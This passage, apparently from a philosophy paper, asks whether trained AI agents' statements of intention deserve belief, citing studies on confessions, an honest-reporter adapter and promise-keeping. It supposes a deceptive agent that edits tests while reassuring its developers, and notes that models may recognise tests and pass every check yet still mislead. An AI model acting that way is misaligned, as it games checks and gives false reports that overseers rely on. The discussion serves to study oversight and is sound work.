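The best reply to the objection is to check something other than the reports. The theorem covers training based only on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest also using evidence about internal states. In a deceptive agent, one state might lead to the edit and another to the reassurance. Researchers could look for this by changing the state that drives the edit and checking whether the report changes too. They can also test conduct by giving the agent a reason to break its word when nobody seems to be watching. Shenoy and colleagues could tell true confessions from false ones because they knew independently what each model had learned to do.

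To check a model's activations, researchers would first have to find out which ones serve as an intention to leave the tests alone. If developers then rewarded the model for passing this check, they would be training it to satisfy one more evaluator, so they would need to keep some checks out of the training. Tests of conduct cover only the situations someone thought to try, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. A model can therefore pass every available check and still mislead its developers, though each good check leaves it fewer ways to do so.

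### Authority and certified reliability

Suppose the training works, and independent testers certify that 99 per cent of an agent's statements of intention are true, including in situations unlike those it trained on. The person in charge would be right to believe the agent, but he would be relying on the certificate, much as he might rely on a track record. When a man tells a colleague that he is resigning on Friday, the colleague can believe him without a certificate.

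Some methods widen this difference. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest reporter in an adapter that is switched off while the main model works. This is useful because training the reporter can't affect how the main model behaves. But it makes the reporter less like Max telling a friend what he intends and more like his wife Sarah, who may be right every time she tells the friend what Max intends but isn't the one who will act.

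Training an agent to keep its word comes closer to the human case, because the same agent makes the statement and takes the later action. But it leaves out who can release an agent from a commitment, which is part of what people mean by the word. If a man promises a colleague that he will stay until Friday, she can release him but a passer-by can't. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept their promises even after the person they had promised released them, while larger models and those that reasoned first dropped promises when anyone directly told them they could. Nearly all the models took up a promise again when a bystander told them to. An agent that always did what it last said might therefore still keep promises poorly.

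*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines another problem, which is that an agent can promise something its set-up makes impossible. It might offer to check the program again tomorrow when nothing will start the agent running then. More training in keeping promises wouldn't help, because the agent's mistake was making this one.

Whether training could give models the authority that people have depends on what that authority is. For a functionalist, a person's reports deserve belief because the state that causes them usually also causes the action. If training gave models a state like that, their reports would deserve belief for the same reason, and the certificate would only be how we learned that they did. Being trained would not by itself set models apart from people, since parents also teach children to own up and to keep their word.

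On Wright's account, people don't earn their authority by being reliable, so showing that a model is reliable couldn't give it that authority. Testing could still help show that a model's sentences express judgements about what it intends, which they must do before the presumption of authority can apply to them. Bilgrami would also want to know whether the agent accepts criticism when it fails and tries to do better.
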